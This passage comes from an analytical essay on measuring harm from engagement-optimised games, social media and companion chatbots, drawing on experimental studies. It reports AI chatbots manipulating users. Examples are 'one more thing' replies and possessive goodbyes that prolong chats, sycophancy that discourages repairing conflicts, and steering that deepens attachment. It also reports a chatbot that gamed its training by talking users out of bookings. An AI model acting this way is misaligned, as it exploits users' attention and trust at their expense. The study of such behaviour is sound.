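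Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for particular apps. Nobody paid them to, but 89 percent set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which would make little sense if they could stop whenever they wanted. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Participants also underestimated their future use, and product B depends on that kind of mistake.

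A product that people overuse can still be valuable to them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Cutting back raised overall well-being in the paid group by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

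People may also use a product only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew the researchers might carry out the deal, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The table gives average amounts for current users.

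| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about, but there is less to miss if everyone leaves. Standard measures of consumer value use the first row, where both apps look valuable, but in the last row the average user would pay to be rid of them.

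Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app when the whole campus was to leave, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it, which is a reason to read the first figure with some caution. Some people may want a month off for everyone without wanting the app gone for good. By comparison, 5 percent of participants wished that Maps, which has no social side, did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues did not study games, but friends who all play the same shooter could be in a similar position.

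The evidence on games is more reassuring. Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, combined publishers' play records with repeated surveys of 38,935 players of seven games, including Apex Legends. They estimated that an extra hour of play a day changes a player's mood by about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale. At that rate, a typical player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a difference. The estimate for life satisfaction was also close to zero. Players who felt they played by choice tended to feel better afterwards, and those who felt pressure to play may have felt slightly worse, though that result is less certain.

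This study was not randomised, and at most 3 percent of the players the publishers invited took part. Many then dropped out. When Vuorre and colleagues assumed that the missing players felt worse or better than expected, the estimated effect of play time changed direction. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 703 adults across 150 Nintendo games. How players valued their play time predicted their well-being, but hours played did not. The tests could not rule out a small effect of hours.

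These results conflict less than they seem to. Allcott and colleagues found that people use social media more than they would choose to, but that cutting back hardly changes how they feel about their lives. An hour lost to an unwanted habit can be a real loss but too small to measurably change life satisfaction. Vuorre and colleagues measured total play time, so their results can't show whether a particular matchmaker or offer is good for players.

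Studies have linked chatbot use to both worse and better outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. More intense early interaction predicted continued chatbot use, but use for companionship did not. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Users who spent more days and minutes with it were doing somewhat better after four weeks, but the number of messages they sent was unrelated to how they were doing. Neither study assigned use at random, so the Ash result may only reflect that people who were already improving kept using it.

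### Would users continue if they knew?

If people would leave once they learned how a system works, the operator is profiting from their ignorance. The surveys in the Papaya case only asked people what they would do. A better test would have been to tell a randomly chosen group of customers about the bots and record whether they kept paying. Even then, some might have left because they had been deceived rather than because they objected to the bots themselves.

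For a companion app, the equivalent is to tell users that some replies are likely to prolong a conversation, then see who stays. In the last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants recognised "one more thing" as manipulative, but it did not make them want to abandon the app. This may not be informed consent, though it resembles it. More than half of Allcott's participants thought they used their phones too much, and Bursztyn's students kept using apps they would have paid to have removed from campus.

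So it matters when people choose. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would reject it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. In their experiment, people chose time limits in advance, since a limit set one day took effect the next. A game could likewise let players choose today how it will match them tomorrow, and a companion app could ask in the morning whether it may try to prolong that evening's conversation.

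People choosing in advance can be wrong about what they will enjoy, and they may not understand a technical explanation. A limit that nobody can change may also block a use that someone needs, while one they can cancel immediately does little. As a compromise, Allcott and colleagues are studying delays of 2 to 20 minutes, which would let a craving pass before the user decides.

### Does satisfaction rise with engagement?

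A company that already runs A/B tests can also ask users about something other than how much they use the product. The match-three experiment that Ascarza and colleagues analysed included no such question, so they could not say whether players who returned because of easier boards were glad they did.

Asking players would have taken little effort. About 1,900 answers from each group, a small fraction of the players involved, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, the size of the well-being effect in Allcott's paid group. The company would have to wait some time before asking, and include people who had quit, because those who remain are probably the most satisfied.

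Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured later outcomes for users of a chatbot. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At high settings it was warm, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings, while at low settings it was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

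| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging it seemed, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it seemed, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | no detectable difference |
| Social health after four weeks | no detectable difference |

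The warmer versions lost much of their appeal over the month, yet people became more attached to them and were no healthier for it. A company that tested them for a day would have overestimated how much people would like them later. For 23 percent of participants, attachment grew while liking fell. That figure includes people who talked to the colder versions. The warmer versions led to this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 who used them. The study fixed the schedule of conversations, so it could not measure whether the warmer versions made people talk for longer.

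The result depends heavily on which outcome a company measures. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Science* paper on sycophancy, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality, even though these replies made them less willing to repair a conflict. A rating given straight after a reply is too similar to engagement to serve as a check on it. General well-being is also a poor measure, because any single product barely affects it. Asking people a month later whether they regret the time they spent is probably more informative than either.

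### What disappears with the objective?

If a behaviour goes away when a developer removes the engagement objective and changes nothing else, the objective was causing it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made a comparison of this kind on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from its engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked.

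NetEase's live test did much the same for matchmaking, and players completed fewer matches when the system optimised for even matches instead of engagement. Wang and colleagues published only totals, so it is unclear which pairings produced the extra play. Someone with the match records could check, for example, whether the engagement versions gave weaker players harder opponents after a win.

The closest equivalent among chatbots is Han and colleagues' test of Meta AI, in which the version trained without users' heart reactions was less bubbly. This makes it fairly clear that training on those reactions made the chatbot bubblier.

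Judging an objective is difficult partly because something else would have to replace it. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but may have shown people more tweets that agreed with their views. How a researcher judges an engagement ranking therefore depends partly on what they compare it with.

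If a company removes engagement from the training reward but still picks the version with the most return visits, the chatbot may change very little. A companion chatbot that learned its possessive goodbyes from romantic fiction would keep using them after the company removed every engagement target, and they would serve users no better than before. Removing engagement targets can identify a cause, but the other tests are needed to determine whether there was any harm.

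### Who loses when the average gains?

Suppose a change makes 95 percent of users better off by 0.05 standard deviations and the other 5 percent worse off by 0.5. The average rises by about 0.02, and a company that looks only at averages will count this as an improvement.

Call of Duty's experiment shows the value of breaking results down by group. With looser matching, more of the top tenth of players came back, but fewer of the other players did. In the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model gave harmful encouragement to as few as 2 percent of users, too few to lower average approval. Overuse of social media also varies widely between people. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to social media use for 22 percent of Allcott's participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

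A game company records every player's skill, but a chatbot company may have no record of who is lonely or easily persuaded. It could divide users in many other ways, but searching through many groups would produce false alarms even if the change harmed nobody. The company could instead follow individuals, as Kirk and colleagues did, and compare how many people in each version got much worse, which doesn't require knowing in advance who is at risk.

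Some of the people who lose are not users. When Bursztyn and colleagues included students who did not use TikTok, the average amount that participants would pay to close it on campus rose from $24 to $43. A company's own data leave out such non-users, including people whose partners never apologise to them because a chatbot took the partner's side.

A system does not deserve condemnation just because some users lose, particularly in matchmaking, where every match has a loser. The size of the losses matters more, as do whether the same people keep bearing them and whether the company chose those people because they were profitable.

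### Does it work only when hidden?

EA hid the difficulty changes in its match-three game partly so that players would still feel proud of winning, whereas Papaya needed secrecy to sell contests whose results it had already chosen.

A company could measure how much such an effect depends on secrecy by telling a random half of its players how it sets the difficulty. The test would have to include players on the default boards, because the announcement itself might drive people away. If easier boards brought back as many extra players among those who were told as among those who weren't, the company had no need to hide how it set the difficulty.

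A system can pass this test and still deserve criticism. Users can see a companion chatbot's "one more thing", but the company may hide whether it trained or selected the chatbot to say such things. Users can also form a false impression when nothing is hidden. In Kirk's study, participants whose chatbot had no access to their earlier conversations still rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points higher for personalisation.

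Operators also keep secrets for ordinary reasons. Activision's experiment was more reliable because players did not know about it, and a published matchmaking algorithm can help cheaters. To find out why a company hid something, an investigator usually needs its internal messages, as in the Papaya case.

### How conversation differs from a game

These tests are harder to apply to a chatbot, mostly because there is less to compare its behaviour with. In a game, an auditor can calculate the probability of winning from two skill ratings and compare it with 50 percent, or with how often players actually win. There is no formula for how often a chatbot should agree with someone who has quarrelled with a friend. Cheng and colleagues built a reference from the answers of advice columnists and Reddit users, but they point out that it probably reflects American norms and is not meant as an ideal.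 Many other replies, such as a chatbot's response to a goodbye, don't have a reference like this.

A chatbot also has far more possible actions than a matchmaker. If 100 people are waiting, a one-on-one matchmaker can give a player one of 99 opponents, and EOMM reduces each of those choices to the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. A reply of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could take 10^60 forms. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones still can't be reduced to three numbers. Auditors have to sort replies into kinds, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes, and may miss a kind nobody has thought of. Training can lead a chatbot to behaviour that nobody anticipated. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false reports of successful bookings, their chatbot talked users out of booking instead.

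The most serious difficulty is that replies can change what the user wants. In Kleinberg's model, the user's preferences stay fixed, so the product can always be measured against them. But in Kirk's study, after a month with the relationship-seeking versions, participants were more interested in AI companionship, rated the chatbot about 14 points higher as a friend, and were somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship or the belief in consciousness a month later.

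If a company asks these people whether they are happy with the chatbot, the chatbot has helped to shape the answer. Recording what people want before they start, and comparing them with a randomly chosen control group, would reveal the change in what they want, but not whether it was for the worse, because people also discover new interests that they are glad of. Games can create habits and make players want a rival's rifle, but a chatbot can also offer reasons or reassurance to someone who is having doubts, which a matchmaker cannot do.

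Conversations, on the other hand, leave a record that people can read. Statistical audits need many results because a suspicious match looks much like an unlucky one, but anyone can see what is wrong with "No, you're not going." In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

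Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm. But ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgments or sent messages it had written for them. Some regretted those messages, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Transcripts can therefore sometimes show later outcomes that immediate ratings miss.

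Transcripts have limits as evidence. The tool that rates them can make mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they rarely learned what a user did next. A transcript also can't show whether the company rewarded a reply or the model picked it up from human writing. League of Legends players can look up each other's match records, but most chats are private, as they should be, so outside researchers have to ask users to share their conversations or hold test conversations of their own.
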